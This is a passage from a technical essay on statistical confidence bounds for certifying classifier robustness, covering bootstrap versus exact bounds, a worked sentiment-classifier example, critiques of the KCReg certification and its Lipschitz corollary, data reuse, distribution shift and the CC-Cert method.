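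The exact method for proportions, due to Clopper and Pearson, handles this case correctly. If x of m independent pairs fail, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σ C(m, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(m − i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to x.

With no failures, this reduces to the formula used earlier for 300 trials, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m), which gives 0.0295 for 100 pairs.

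Clopper–Pearson applies directly only when the ratio takes two values, as it does with the 0-1 loss if the floor equals the radius and every pair beyond the radius counts as zero. For other bounded ratios, a cruder version treats every nonzero ratio as the largest possible one, bounds the share of nonzero ratios, and multiplies that bound by the maximum ratio. This is valid because it can only overstate the average, and it works well when nonzero ratios are very rare.

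An informal way to repair the bootstrap is to add to the data one imaginary pair with the largest possible ratio. In the all-zero sample, the percentile bound becomes 3/101, or 0.0297, which is almost the exact value. In the 20-pair example, it becomes 6/21, or 0.286, compared with the exact 0.283. Two examples don't prove that the repair works in general, but it does remove the absurd bound of zero.

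### Infinite variance

Rare large ratios can be a bigger problem when the ratio has no maximum. Sun and colleagues' algorithm uses no distance floor, so the ratio's variance can be infinite even if its average is finite. Athreya's *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* (1987) shows that the ordinary bootstrap can then fail however large the sample is. For a class of heavy-tailed distributions, the distribution of the resampled averages stays random, changing from one sample to the next, instead of converging to the correct one.

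Hall (1990), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, traces the problem to a few extreme values in the sample. Suppose one ratio is larger than all the others combined. A resample of the same size omits it about 37% of the time, includes it once about 37% of the time, and includes it twice about 18% of the time. The resampled averages therefore form clusters whose spacing is set by that one ratio. A new sample would have a different largest ratio and therefore different clusters.

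*Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) proves that finite variance is also necessary for even a very mild form of the bootstrap to work with probability 1.

One remedy is to draw resamples much smaller than the original sample, an approach that Miguel Arcones credits to Athreya. But Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor note in *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* (2013) that consistent subsampling methods give much wider confidence sets. With a bounded loss, the distance floor is a simpler solution.

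### Bounds that hold at every sample size

A floor also gives the ratio a known maximum, b, which allows confidence bounds that don't rely on large samples. With the 0-1 loss, b = 1/τ. The formulas below apply to m independent pairs with ratios between 0 and b.

Hoeffding's inequality gives

U = ε̂ + b · √( ln(1/α) / (2m) ).

The margin depends only on the range of the ratio and the number of pairs. The formula also holds for the average over all pairs of n points, with m equal to n/2 rounded down, so there is no need to discard pairs.

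The margin can be very wide if the ratio is usually zero, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable data possible within the range. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance, S², instead:

U = ε̂ + √( 2S² ln(2/α) / m ) + 7b · ln(2/α) / (3(m − 1)).

This comes from a theorem by Maurer and Pontil, which Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, use to certify image classifiers. The last term allows for the chance that the sample variance is too low. It shrinks in proportion to 1/m, much faster than Hoeffding's margin. (A version with ln(1/α) in place of ln(2/α) appears in Liang (2025), *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*. It gives a lower bound than the theorem as Zhai and colleagues quote it, so the version above is the safer choice.)

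A further method comes from betting. Liang reports that it is tighter than the empirical Bernstein bound and allows continuous monitoring, so a user can keep adding data until the bound is good enough. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed the method for bounded variables. To see the idea, divide the ratios by b so that they lie between 0 and 1, and ask whether their true average could be as high as some value q. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the ratios will come in below q. After each ratio X, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

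1 + λ(q − X).

The gambler can change the stake λ from round to round, but must choose it before seeing X and keep it between 0 and 1/(1 − q) so that wealth never becomes negative. If the true average is q or more, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the expected wealth never exceeds 1. A version of Markov's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 1/20. So if the gambler reaches 20 units, one can reject q with 95% confidence. The upper bound is the largest q that is not rejected.

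In the sample of 100 zeros, each zero multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1/(1 − q) at the maximum stake. After all 100, the wealth exceeds 20 if q is above 0.0295, which is the Clopper–Pearson bound. But a single ratio of 1 would have reduced that wealth to zero. At half the maximum stake, the bound rises to 0.057, but the gambler still has money left after an occasional ratio of 1. Practical versions of the method adjust the stake as the data come in.

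The next table compares the 95% bounds when the ratio is 1 for a failing pair and 0 otherwise:

| Method | 100 pairs, none failing | 7,500 pairs, none failing | 7,500 pairs, 75 failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 0 | 0 | 1.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 2.95% | 0.04% | 1.2% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 8.7% | 0.11% | 1.4% |
| Hoeffding | 12.2% | 1.4% | 2.4% |

Zhai and colleagues found the same order between the two middle rows. They certified nine image classifiers twice, once from votes with Clopper–Pearson and once from predicted probabilities with empirical Bernstein. The certified radii were consistently larger with Clopper–Pearson. Some of the gap remained even when they sharpened the probabilities until they were practically votes, so that part comes from the bound itself.

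The choice of the floor τ matters more for the failure bound than for the average alone. The failure bound is Uδ/η, so with b = 1/τ, Hoeffding's margin adds an amount proportional to δ/τ. With 7,500 pairs and η = 1, the margin adds 1.4 percentage points when the radius δ equals τ and 14 when δ is ten times τ.

### Why there must be a maximum

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no useful guaranteed bound exists without a floor. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, sets out the consequences for confidence bounds. If a method has 95% coverage for every distribution in a sufficiently rich class, its interval must include each possible value of the mean, however large, at least 95% of the time, whichever of those distributions the data come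 from.

Suppose that some rule computes a finite upper bound on the average of non-negative ratios from 7,500 independent pairs. If we take any well-behaved classifier and alter the data so that about one pair in 750,000 has an enormous ratio, a sample of 7,500 pairs misses the altered pairs 99% of the time. It then looks just like a sample from the original data, so the rule returns the same bound as before. But the altered pairs raise the true average, by 0.02 if their ratio is 15,000 and by 2 if it is 1.5 million. Whatever bound the rule tends to return, a large enough ratio puts the true average above it.

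Such ratios are plausible, since inconsistent labels can change the loss by 1 over a distance of 1/15,000. One pair in 750,000 is far too rare to find by inspecting a sample of this size.

Assuming finite variance doesn't help, because the altered data have finite variance however large the ratio is. A numerical limit on the ratio does help. If the ratio can't exceed 10, altering one pair in 750,000 raises the average by at most about 0.000013. A guaranteed confidence level therefore requires the distance floor and, for cross-entropy, clipping as well.

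The theorem applies to every version of the bootstrap. For any one distribution with finite variance, the percentile bound's coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows, but the sample size needed depends on the distribution, which the user doesn't know.

### What "certified" can mean

An exact bound keeps the share of false statements at or below α for every data distribution. A bootstrap bound can only be expected to keep it close to α, and only if the sample is large enough for the distribution at hand. Liang warns that approximate intervals can overestimate robustness when samples are small or probabilities are extreme. Good classifiers, which are the best candidates for certification, have failure probabilities near zero, where the bootstrap is least reliable.

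There is still a reasonable case for the bootstrap, because it is much tighter than Hoeffding's bound, uses all the pairs in a sample, and is accurate when failures are common enough to show up. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, compared the Clopper–Pearson bound with an even simpler normal approximation. Averaged over 100 trials, the gap between the two was small and shrank rapidly beyond 100 draws. However, an average over trials can hide the samples in which the approximation fails, and their analysis excludes true probabilities near 0 and 1.

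Markov's inequality also provides some protection against a U that is too low. In the earlier comparison of three losses, the cross-entropy failure bound was 29% when the true failure rate was 4%, so U could have been seven times too low without making the certificate false. But this protection depends on the data, and the methods that tighten the certificate remove it. With the 0-1 loss, a floor equal to the radius, and no contribution from far pairs, the failure bound equals the true failure rate when U equals the true sensitivity, so any lower U makes the certificate false.

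A floor also limits how wrong the bootstrap can be. If the sample misses an event of probability p, that event adds at most pb to the sensitivity. In the 100-pair example, the bound of zero was wrong by one percentage point. An error of this size may be tolerable when comparing two versions of a model before release, as Sun and colleagues suggest doing. It is harder to defend in a certificate, which may be needed precisely to distinguish a failure rate of zero from one of 1%.

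When the ratio is bounded and the sample is large, the exact methods give upper bounds nearly as tight as the bootstrap's, so there is little reason to call a bootstrap bound "certified". With 75 failures among 7,500 pairs, the bootstrap bound is 1.2%, the empirical Bernstein bound is 1.4%, and the Clopper–Pearson bound, where it applies, is about 1.2%.

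## A worked certificate, the published results and the assumptions

Suppose a company wants to certify a sentiment classifier. It takes 2,000 labelled reviews that were not used in training and randomly splits them into 1,000 independent pairs. It uses the straight-line loss, which falls from 1 to 0 as the probability of the correct class rises from ½ to 0.9. Before looking at the data, the company fixes the layer, the distance and a floor τ of 0.1. The radius δ is also 0.1, and the tolerance η is 0.5. A near pair therefore fails if, for example, the correct class has a probability of 0.95 at one point and 0.65 at the other. No ratio can exceed 1/0.1 = 10.

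The invented data look like this:

| Pairs | Distance | Loss change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | below 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 110 | below 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 630 | above 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The ratios add up to 200, so the estimated sensitivity is 0.20. Their standard deviation is 1.0. Ten of the 120 near pairs fail.

### From 1,000 pairs to a certificate

The company wants to limit both the share of all pairs that are near and fail (the joint bound) and the share of near pairs that fail (the conditional bound). The conditional bound also requires a lower limit on the share of pairs that are near, so the company computes that limit and U at 97.5% confidence each, which makes it 95% confident that both hold.

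1. The bootstrap standard interval gives U = 0.20 + 1.96 × 1.0/√1,000 = 0.262.
2. The joint bound is Uδ/η = 0.262 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.052.
3. For 120 near pairs in 1,000, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the probability of a near pair is 0.10.
4. The conditional bound is 0.052/0.10 = 0.52.

We can then certify with 95% confidence that at most 5.2% of random pairs are near pairs that fail, and that at most 52% of near pairs fail.

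The 5.2% and the 52% describe the same classifier, although the 5.2% sounds much better. If the company advertised "94.8% certified robustness", most of that figure would come from the 88% of pairs that are not near. A classifier that failed on every near pair would still score about 88%. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the proportion of near pairs is 14.2%, so the company could have certified a joint bound of 14.2% without measuring any losses. A joint bound is therefore informative only to the extent that it is below 14.2%.

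In the sample, 1% of all pairs are near pairs that fail, and the other 4.2 points of the 5.2% are slack. One point arises because the failing pairs have a loss change of 1, twice the tolerance. The far pairs add two points, and the allowance for sampling error adds 1.2.

The company could have removed the far pairs' contribution by deciding in advance to set the ratio to zero beyond the radius. The estimated sensitivity would then be 0.10, the joint bound 3.2% and the conditional bound 32%. These bounds are much tighter and need no extra data, but 32% is still about four times the failure rate among near pairs in the sample, which is 8.3%.

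### How far to trust the 0.262

The ten near failures account for half of the estimated sensitivity and nearly all of the variance. If the whole population has the composition in the table, the true sensitivity is 0.20. A sample with only five near failures instead of ten typically gives an estimate of 0.15 and an upper bound of 0.195, which is below the true value. When the smaller variation among the far pairs is included, about 6% of samples give a bound that is too low, compared with the intended 2.5%. The BCa bootstrap, which corrects for skew, raises U to about 0.28 and the joint bound to 5.6%.

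Bounds that hold at every sample size cost more. The next table applies empirical Bernstein and Hoeffding to the same data, then to a sample of 10,000 pairs with the same proportions:

| Method | U | Joint | Conditional | Joint, 10,000 pairs | Conditional, 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap (standard interval) | 0.262 | 5.2% | 52% | 4.4% | 39% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.396 | 7.9% | 79% | 4.8% | 42% |
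| Hoeffding | 0.629 | 12.6% | above 100% | 6.7% | 59% |

With 1,000 pairs, Hoeffding's joint bound is only slightly better than the 14.2% obtained without using any losses, and its conditional bound certifies nothing. Empirical Bernstein does better because the standard deviation is only a tenth of the largest possible ratio. Slightly more than half of its margin comes from the term that allows for an underestimated variance. That term shrinks quickly as the number of pairs grows, so at 10,000 pairs the guaranteed bound is close to the bootstrap's.

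The other slack would remain even with unlimited pairs. The joint bound would be 4% and the conditional bound 33%, because the average ratio would still be 0.20 and the near pairs would still be 12% of the total.

### Training with the sensitivity as a penalty

Sun and colleagues used their certificate to compare a model before and after a training method they call KCReg. During ordinary training, a network adjusts its weights to reduce its loss on small batches of data. KCReg adds the estimated sensitivity to what the network has to reduce:

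training loss = average loss on the batch + λ × estimated sensitivity.

The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. For each batch, the method picks one hidden layer at random and computes the average ratio there. Users can favour early or late layers by changing the probability of picking each layer.

Many rival methods are slow because they search for a damaging perturbation at every training step, whereas KCReg only compares points already in the batch. Sun and colleagues report that training with KCReg was up to twice as fast as retraining on TextFooler's successful attacks, and up to three times as fast as ALUM, which perturbs the network's internal representation of the words during training.

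They then attacked film-review classifiers with TextFooler and with BERT-Attack, a similar program that uses the language model BERT to propose replacement words. These are their 2024 results, as percentages of reviews classified correctly:

| Model | Training | No attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ordinary | 93.6 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| GPT-2 | KCReg | 94.9 | 87.8 | 90.6 |
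| BERT | ordinary | 93.6 | 47.9 | 45.2 |
| BERT | KCReg | 94.8 | 75.1 | 84.9 |
| T5 | ordinary | 93.7 | 53.9 | 39.3 |
| T5 | KCReg | 94.9 | 89.3 | 91.3 |

KCReg also beat both rival methods on every model under both attacks. For GPT-2 under TextFooler, retraining on attacks reached 64.5% and ALUM reached 49.4%. The benchmark used 5,000 reviews, so sampling error is under one percentage point, too small to account for gains of this size.

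On ANLI, a set of reasoning problems that people wrote to fool language models, the gains over ordinary training were much smaller. Seven of the nine comparisons showed gains of less than five points, and one showed a loss.

There are also reasons to be careful with the IMDB results. The ordinary models trained for 20 passes through the data and the KCReg models for 50, so some of the gain could come from longer training. The comparison with ALUM is fairer because it also trained for 50 passes. Sun and colleagues tried several ways of favouring early or late layers and reported the most robust version of each model. This choice hardly matters for GPT-2 and T5, because even the worst setting in their comparison gave 84.9% and 88.1% under TextFooler. For BERT, however, the worst setting gave 68.2%, slightly below the 69.2% from retraining on attacks.

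Any positive penalty strength λ brought a large improvement, and repeatedly raising it tenfold added little more. The attacks that still succeeded may be those where TextFooler had changed the review's true sentiment. Alternatively, the penalty may make attacks harder to find without removing them. TextFooler chooses which words to replace by measuring how the predicted probabilities change, so it gets little guidance from a network whose probabilities hardly change until the prediction flips. An attack designed with the penalty in mind could distinguish between the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

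### The published certification

The certification results cover only layer 6 of GPT-2, before and after KCReg. Sun and colleagues plot the certified value against the radius, from 0 to about 67, with one curve for each tolerance. They conclude that regularisation increased certified robustness.

The appendix gives no table of certified values, and it doesn't state the confidence level, the number of resamples or the number of data points for this experiment. It also doesn't give the typical distance between two reviews at layer 6, so readers can't tell whether a radius of 67 is tiny or large enough to include every pair. It is also unclear how deep layer 6 is in the model. It is halfway through the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, but the paper's table of attack results lists GPT-2 at about 1.5 billion parameters, and that version has 48 layers. The axis is labeled "Certified Robustness",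 but the caption calls it the probability of the non-robust examples. The label is probably right, because the algorithm returns one minus a failure bound.

The flaws in the theorem affect the meaning of these numbers more than their size. As the previous section showed, the algorithm returns almost exactly one minus the joint failure bound. On the invented data, the printed formula with 1,000 resamples gives a "bound" on the sensitivity of 0.198 and a certified value of 96.0%. The corrected calculation gives a modestly lower value of 94.8%. But the paper presents its output as a limit on failures among points near the sample, and the corresponding figure for near pairs is 48%.

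If the code follows the printed formula, the curves can't be taken as 95% guarantees either. The code evidently departs from the printed algorithm, since the undivided sum would have made the certified value zero at almost any radius. It is unclear from the paper whether the code also corrects the sign and the division by √k.

These errors affect both models alike, so they matter less to the comparison between them than the scale of distances in the hidden layers. As in a ReLU network, one can stretch these distances in GPT-2 with practically no effect on its predictions, because GPT-2 normalises its hidden states before each block uses them. KCReg may therefore have lowered the sensitivity partly by stretching distances.

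The attack results suggest that KCReg changed GPT-2's behaviour, but the certification curves don't show how much of the improvement is real rather than an effect of scale. Plotting the curves against the radius divided by the typical distance between reviews would have removed that effect.

### Data the classifier has already seen

The invented company used fresh reviews. If it had instead certified on its training data, and the classifier had memorised those reviews so that its loss on each was zero, all 1,000 ratios would have been zero.

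No confidence bound can correct for testing a classifier on the reviews it was trained on. The crude version of Clopper–Pearson, which treats every nonzero ratio as the largest possible, normally holds at any sample size. With no nonzero ratios in the sample, it limits their share to 0.37% with 97.5% confidence, so U is 0.037 and the joint failure bound is 0.7%. But on new reviews, the sensitivity is 0.20 and 1% of pairs are near failures. The bound is wrong because its proof assumes that the classifier was fixed before the pairs were drawn, whereas training had already adjusted the classifier to these reviews.

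Less direct reuse causes the same problem. When developers use data to decide when to stop training, set λ or choose between two versions of a model, they fit the classifier to that data. For IMDB, Sun and colleagues divided the 25,000 test reviews into 10,000 for validation and 15,000 for testing. A split like this supports a valid certificate if developers make every choice on the validation part and don't use the rest during development.

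The pairs must also be independent. If the 1,000 pairs were 250 distinct pairs that each appeared four times, perhaps because the company had collected the same reviews from several websites, the estimated sensitivity would still be 0.20. But its standard error would double, raising the correct U to 0.32, the joint bound to 6.5% and the conditional bound to 79%. The usual formula would miss this increase because it would still use a sample size of 1,000. Removing copies within the sample helps, but reviews by one prolific writer can be just as dependent even if they share no sentences.

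### Choosing the best of twelve layers

The company fixed its layer in advance. If it instead computed a certificate at each of 12 layers, with a 5% risk of error for each, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 60%. If it then published only the best-looking certificate, that one would be more likely than the others to be false.

The standard remedy is to divide α by the number of candidates. All 12 certificates then hold together with 95% confidence, so the published one holds too, however the company picked it. Here α/12 is 0.42%, or 0.21% for each of the two limits, which raises the multiplier in the bootstrap bound from 1.96 to 2.87.

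| | One layer | Best of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, joint bound | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| Bootstrap, conditional bound | 52% | 63% |
| Empirical Bernstein, joint bound | 7.9% | 9.6% |
| Empirical Bernstein, conditional bound | 79% | above 100% |

This table keeps the same data for the chosen layer, to isolate the effect of choosing among candidates. The bound rises slowly as candidates are added. If the company also compared two distances and three loss functions, it would have 72 candidates instead of 12, but the bootstrap's joint bound would rise only from 5.8% to 6.1%. The extra decimal places of confidence are somewhat suspect, though, because the bootstrap now has to estimate the far tail of a skewed distribution from ten large ratios, which is where it is weakest.

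Choosing the layer on different data often gives a tighter certificate. The company could compare all 12 layers on its validation reviews, pick one, and certify only that layer on the 1,000 fresh pairs at the full α. A poor choice would then loosen the certificate without invalidating it.

The radius and the tolerance don't add to the count, because one U covers every tolerance and every radius from τ up. Each model counts separately, so if the company certifies a classifier before and after a change and wants both certificates to hold, it needs α/2 for each.

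Dividing α is no longer enough if developers keep adjusting the model in response to its certified score. By the twentieth version, the classifier depends on the certification sample, so the company is in effect certifying on training data again and needs a new sample of reviews.

### When the population changes

The certificate describes the population that supplied the reviews. If the company later receives different reviews, how much worse can the failure rate be?

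One way to measure the change is total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between two populations. It runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations with nothing in common. If a fraction t of future reviews comes from a new source and the rest come from the old population, the distance between the old and future populations is at most t.

A pair contains two reviews, so the change can enter twice. Replacing the first review's population alters the probability of a near failure by at most t, and replacing the second review's population alters it by at most t again. Therefore

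new joint bound = Uδ/η + 2t.

With t = 0.01, the company's joint bound rises from 5.2% to 7.2%, and with t = 0.05 it rises to 15.2%.

The conditional bound suffers more. In the worst case, the change turns near pairs that passed into near pairs that fail, which adds 2t to the numerator and leaves the denominator alone:

new conditional bound = (Uδ/η + 2t) / q_L,

where q_L is the lower limit on the probability of a near pair in the original population. At t = 0.01 this is 72%, up from 52%. By t = 0.024 it has reached 100%, so replacing about one review in forty can use up the whole guarantee.

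These are worst cases, and most changes do less harm. But total variation doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. If the website starts adding the same footer to every review, no new text matches an old one, so t is 1 and the formula allows any failure rate, even though the classifier might be unaffected.

A company also can't usually measure t by comparing two samples of reviews, because almost every review is unique and even samples from the same population have hardly any texts in common. In practice, the company has to base t on knowledge of where the data originate, such as a record that no more than 1% of submissions arrive through a new app. The certificate covers labelled reviews, so the population also changes if annotators become stricter about what they call favourable, even if the texts stay the same.

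### An attacker who searches

An attacker can cause an extreme change of population. Someone who has found one failing review can submit it every time, which brings t close to 1.

The certificate can't exclude this, because it only limits how much of the data fails, and some inputs can still fail within that limit. Suppose the company's classifier breaks down on one review in a million. An attacker needs only one such review, but in random use these reviews add at most 0.0002 percentage points to the joint failure rate, which is too little to detect with a sample of 1,000 pairs.

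An attacker needs little skill to find an input that makes the classifier fail if such inputs are even moderately common. Suppose that 1% of the inputs near some review cause a failure, and that an attacker can sample from the nearby inputs at random. The probability of finding at least one failure in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Sun and colleagues allowed TextFooler 300 queries per attack when they generated attacks for retraining, and TextFooler selects its attempts far better than chance.

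The certified rate can't be used to estimate how much effort an attack takes either, because it is an average over the whole population. An attacker who can choose where to start will look for the reviews with the most failing neighbours.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that even certified robustness in its usual, stricter sense does not yet make a model secure. The obstacles they list include the lack of clear criteria for practitioners to evaluate a certification scheme, and the security risks when users take "guaranteed" robustness at face value. Both concerns are more serious for an average over random pairs. A buyer who reads "94.8% certified" on a product page will probably assume that an attack fails 94.8% of the time, but the calculation does not support that.

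### A hidden-layer radius is not an input radius

A user can't tell by reading two reviews whether they are close together in the chosen layer. Changing one word might move a review by 3 in that layer, far outside the company's radius of 0.1, so the certificate would not cover that edit. Two reviews of different films, with hardly a word in common, might be 0.05 apart, which is within the radius.

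For images, a radius in the hidden layer can sometimes be partly translated into a radius at the input. If the layers up to the chosen one never stretch distances by more than a factor K, any input change smaller than δ/K stays within δ in the hidden layer. But these factors multiply across layers. Six layers that each stretch distances by at most 3 have a combined K of 3⁶, or 729, so a hidden radius of 0.1 corresponds to an input radius of only 0.00014. A standard Transformer has no finite K.

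The certificate applies to pairs of points drawn from the data distribution, which generally wouldn't produce a photograph with added noise. The failure bound therefore doesn't limit how often such images fail, even when they are known to stay inside the hidden radius.

Corollary 4.7 in Sun and colleagues' paper claims to bridge this gap. It goes from the sensitivity to a guarantee against every small perturbation of the input, the kind of worst-case robustness that the rest of the method gives up. The classifier picks the class with the highest output score, and its margin at an input is the difference between its two highest scores. For ordinary Euclidean distance, the corollary states that for any t > 0, with probability at least

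1 − εcK/t,

no perturbation shorter than margin/(√2 · t) changes the prediction. Here t is a number the user chooses and no longer a shift in the population. K is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, and c is a constant that relates changes in the output to changes in the loss.

The proof has three steps:

1. An earlier proposition states that, over random pairs of inputs, the average of output change divided by input distance is at most εcK.
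2. By Markov's inequality, this ratio reaches t for at most a share εcK/t of random pairs.
3. An established theorem says that if a classifier's Lipschitz constant is t, no perturbation shorter than margin/(√2 · t) changes its prediction. The proof applies this theorem "assuming that f is t-Lipschitz".

The third step doesn't follow from the second. A Lipschitz constant limits the ratio for every pair of inputs, including inputs that never appear in the data, while Markov's inequality limits it only for most random pairs. In the company's sample, 99% of pairs have a loss ratio of 0.4 or less, but a limit on every pair would have to be at least 10 because some pairs have that ratio. A fixed classifier also either is t-Lipschitz or isn't, so it makes no sense to say that it is t-Lipschitz with probability 99%.

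Inputs on a line are enough for a counterexample. Half the data lie between 0 and 0.001 and belong to class A. The other half lie between 1 and 1.001 and belong to class B. The classifier outputs two scores, (1, 0) throughout the first cluster and (0, 1) throughout the second, so it classifies all the data correctly with a margin of 1. Just outside each cluster, however, the scores change to favor the wrong class, reaching (0, 1) by 0.01 and (1, 0) at 0.99.

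Half of all random pairs have one point in each cluster, and their outputs differ by √2 over a distance of about 1. The other half have no output change, so the average ratio of output change to distance is about 0.71. With t = 10, the last two steps of the proof give a probability of at least 1 − 0.071, or 93%, that no perturbation shorter than 0.07 changes the prediction. But every data point has a misclassified input within 0.011 of it. The scores change by √2 between 0.001 and 0.01, so the classifier's true Lipschitz constant is about 157. With that constant, the theorem in step 3 guarantees a radius of only 0.0045.

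The same example refutes the proposition behind step 1. If the loss is the distance between the two scores and the correct answer, it satisfies the proposition's condition with c = 1, and using the distance between inputs as the representation distance gives K = 1. The classifier's loss is zero at every data point, so its sensitivity is zero. The proposition then implies that its output never changes between random inputs, but it changes for half of all pairs.

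The error is in how the proof handles labels. Sensitivity doesn't penalise a changed answer when the correct label changes too. The proof first considers only pairs with the same label, where a changed answer is penalised, and then applies the result to all pairs, including those with different labels.

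## Other ways to certify the same probability

A certificate can bound the failure rate directly from the number of failures, without using an average. In the company's sample, 10 of the 120 near pairs failed. Given that 120 pairs are near, the number that fail follows a binomial distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson method applies. It gives an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate among near pairs, with 95% confidence. The bound based on the average was 52%, from the same 1,000 pairs.

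### Counting against averaging

More data would narrow this gap but not close it. If the sample grew and kept its proportions, the bound from the count would converge to 8.3%, the share of near pairs that fail, while the bound from the average would converge to 33%. Far pairs double the bound from the average because they contribute half of that average. Markov's inequality doubles it again because the failures had a loss change of 1, twice the tolerance.

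The same ordering appears in real data. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, bounded how often a mild change to an image, such as slight blurring, flips the predicted class, by comparing how far the classifier's output scores typically move with how far they would have to move for a flip. The observed flip rate averaged 5.4%. Markov's inequality gave an average bound of 48.4% from the mean movement and 38.8% from the mean squared movement. Counting how often the scores moved far enough on separate images gave 22.9%, or 26.8% after correcting for sampling error. Even the count exceeded the observed rate, because scores can move a long way without changing their order.

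The averaging certificate can match the count only when it reduces to a count itself. This happens when the loss is 0-1, the floor equals the radius, and far pairs are set to zero.

The average still has the advantage that one estimate covers every tolerance and every radius from the floor up, but this advantage is small for a short list of combinations of tolerance and radius. To certify nine combinations at once by counting, the company would allow each a 5%/9 risk of error, which raises the limit in the example from 14% to 17%.

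A network can also train on the average, as KCReg does, whereas a count of failures has no useful gradient. But the certified quantity doesn't have to be the one used in training, so a company can use the average as a penalty during training and then count failures on fresh data.

### CC-Cert: one image under random transformations

CC-Cert, the 2021 method of Pautov and colleagues, also starts from an average but uses a sharper inequality. It certifies one image at a time against random transformations, such as a rotation by an angle drawn between −10° and 10°.

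Let p be the list of class probabilities for the original image and p_T the list for the transformed one. The method tracks the largest change in any class's probability,

Z = max over classes j of |p_j − p_T,j|,

and compares it with half the margin, h = (p₁ − p₂)/2, where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities for the original image. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, h is 0.25.

If Z is below h, the predicted class can't have changed. To see why, let c be the original top class and j any other class. Then

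p_T,c > p_c − h = p₂ + h ≥ p_j + h > p_T,j.

The two strict inequalities hold because every probability changed by less than h. The equality holds because p_c exceeds p₂ by exactly 2h. So class c still has the highest probability.

So the probability that a random transformation flips the prediction is at most P(Z ≥ h). Markov's inequality would limit this to E[Z]/h. CC-Cert applies Markov's inequality to e^(tZ) instead, for some t > 0, and this is the Chernoff–Cramér method:

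P(Z ≥ h) = P(e^(tZ) ≥ e^(th)) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] / e^(th).

The bound holds for every positive t, which the paper calls a temperature, so one can search for the t that makes it lowest. The result can be much lower than the bound from applying Markov's inequality directly to Z. Suppose Z is spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 and h is 0.25, so the prediction never flips. Markov's inequality on Z gives a bound of 0.05/0.25 = 20%, while the exponential version at t = 100 gives 3 × 10⁻⁸.

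This needs the true average of e^(tZ), and a sample average may be too low. Pautov and colleagues deal with the problem as follows:

1. Apply 200 random transformations to the image and compute Z for each.
2. Calculate the bound from these 200 values at 500 different temperatures and keep the lowest.
3. Repeat the first two steps until there are 30 bounds.
4. Take the highest of the 30 and divide it by a safety factor of 0.9.

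### How safe is the worst of 30?

The paper's theorem limits the probability that the final number is still below the true Chernoff–Cramér bound. Let C be the coefficient of variation of e^(tZ), its standard deviation divided by its mean. With n transformations per batch, k batches and a safety factor s, this probability is less than

(1 / (1 + n(1 − s)²/C²))^k.

The expression in brackets bounds the probability that one batch average falls below a fraction s of the true average, using a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. It is raised to the power k because all k batches have to be too low together. The theorem assumes that C is about 1. With n = 200 and s = 0.9, a single batch fails with probability at most 1/3, and all 30 fail with probability below 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

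These limits depend on C, which is large when failures are rare. Suppose some probability jumps by 1 under 0.1% of transformations and barely moves under the rest. At a high temperature, e^(tZ) is very large in the rare cases and negligible otherwise, so C is about 32. The limit for one batch then rises to 0.998 and the limit for all 30 to 0.94, which is almost no guarantee.

The actual risk in this example is much smaller, because the result is too low only if all 6,000 transformations miss the rare cases, which happens 0.25% of the time. But if the jump occurs under one transformation in 10,000, all 6,000 miss it 55% of the time. The other transformations can then make it look certain that the failure probability is 10⁻¹⁰. The user can't check C from the same sample, because the sample lacks the transformations that would make C large.

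Pautov and colleagues report that their method, CC-Cert, needs fewer samples than Clopper–Pearson. After 6,000 transformations without a flip, Clopper–Pearson gives an upper limit of 0.05%, and certifying 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 30 billion. CC-Cert can certify 10⁻¹⁰ with 6,000. This is partly due to the extra information in the size of Z, as they say, but it also depends on the assumption that the unsampled part of the distribution resembles the sampled part.

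Another gap in the proof is that it treats the temperature as fixed, while the algorithm uses each batch's data to pick the most favorable of 500 temperatures for that batch. Choosing one temperature beforehand, using a separate batch, would fix this.

The experiments used 500 test images each from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits). An image counts as certified if the network classifies it correctly and the bound is below a chosen failure rate. For comparison, the paper also tested each image on a grid of transformations, with 20 settings per parameter, and counted those that the network got right every time. Some of these 2021 results, as percentages of images, were:

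| Data and transformation | Right on the whole grid | Certified at 10⁻⁴ | Certified at 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness ±40% | 58.4 | 55.2 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast ±40% | 91.6 | 69.6 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 73.4 | 71.0 | 64.6 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling and brightness | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| MNIST, rotation ±50° | 18.8 | 16.4 | 11.6 |
| MNIST, rotation ±50°, trained on rotated digits | 98.0 | 97.6 | 97.0 |

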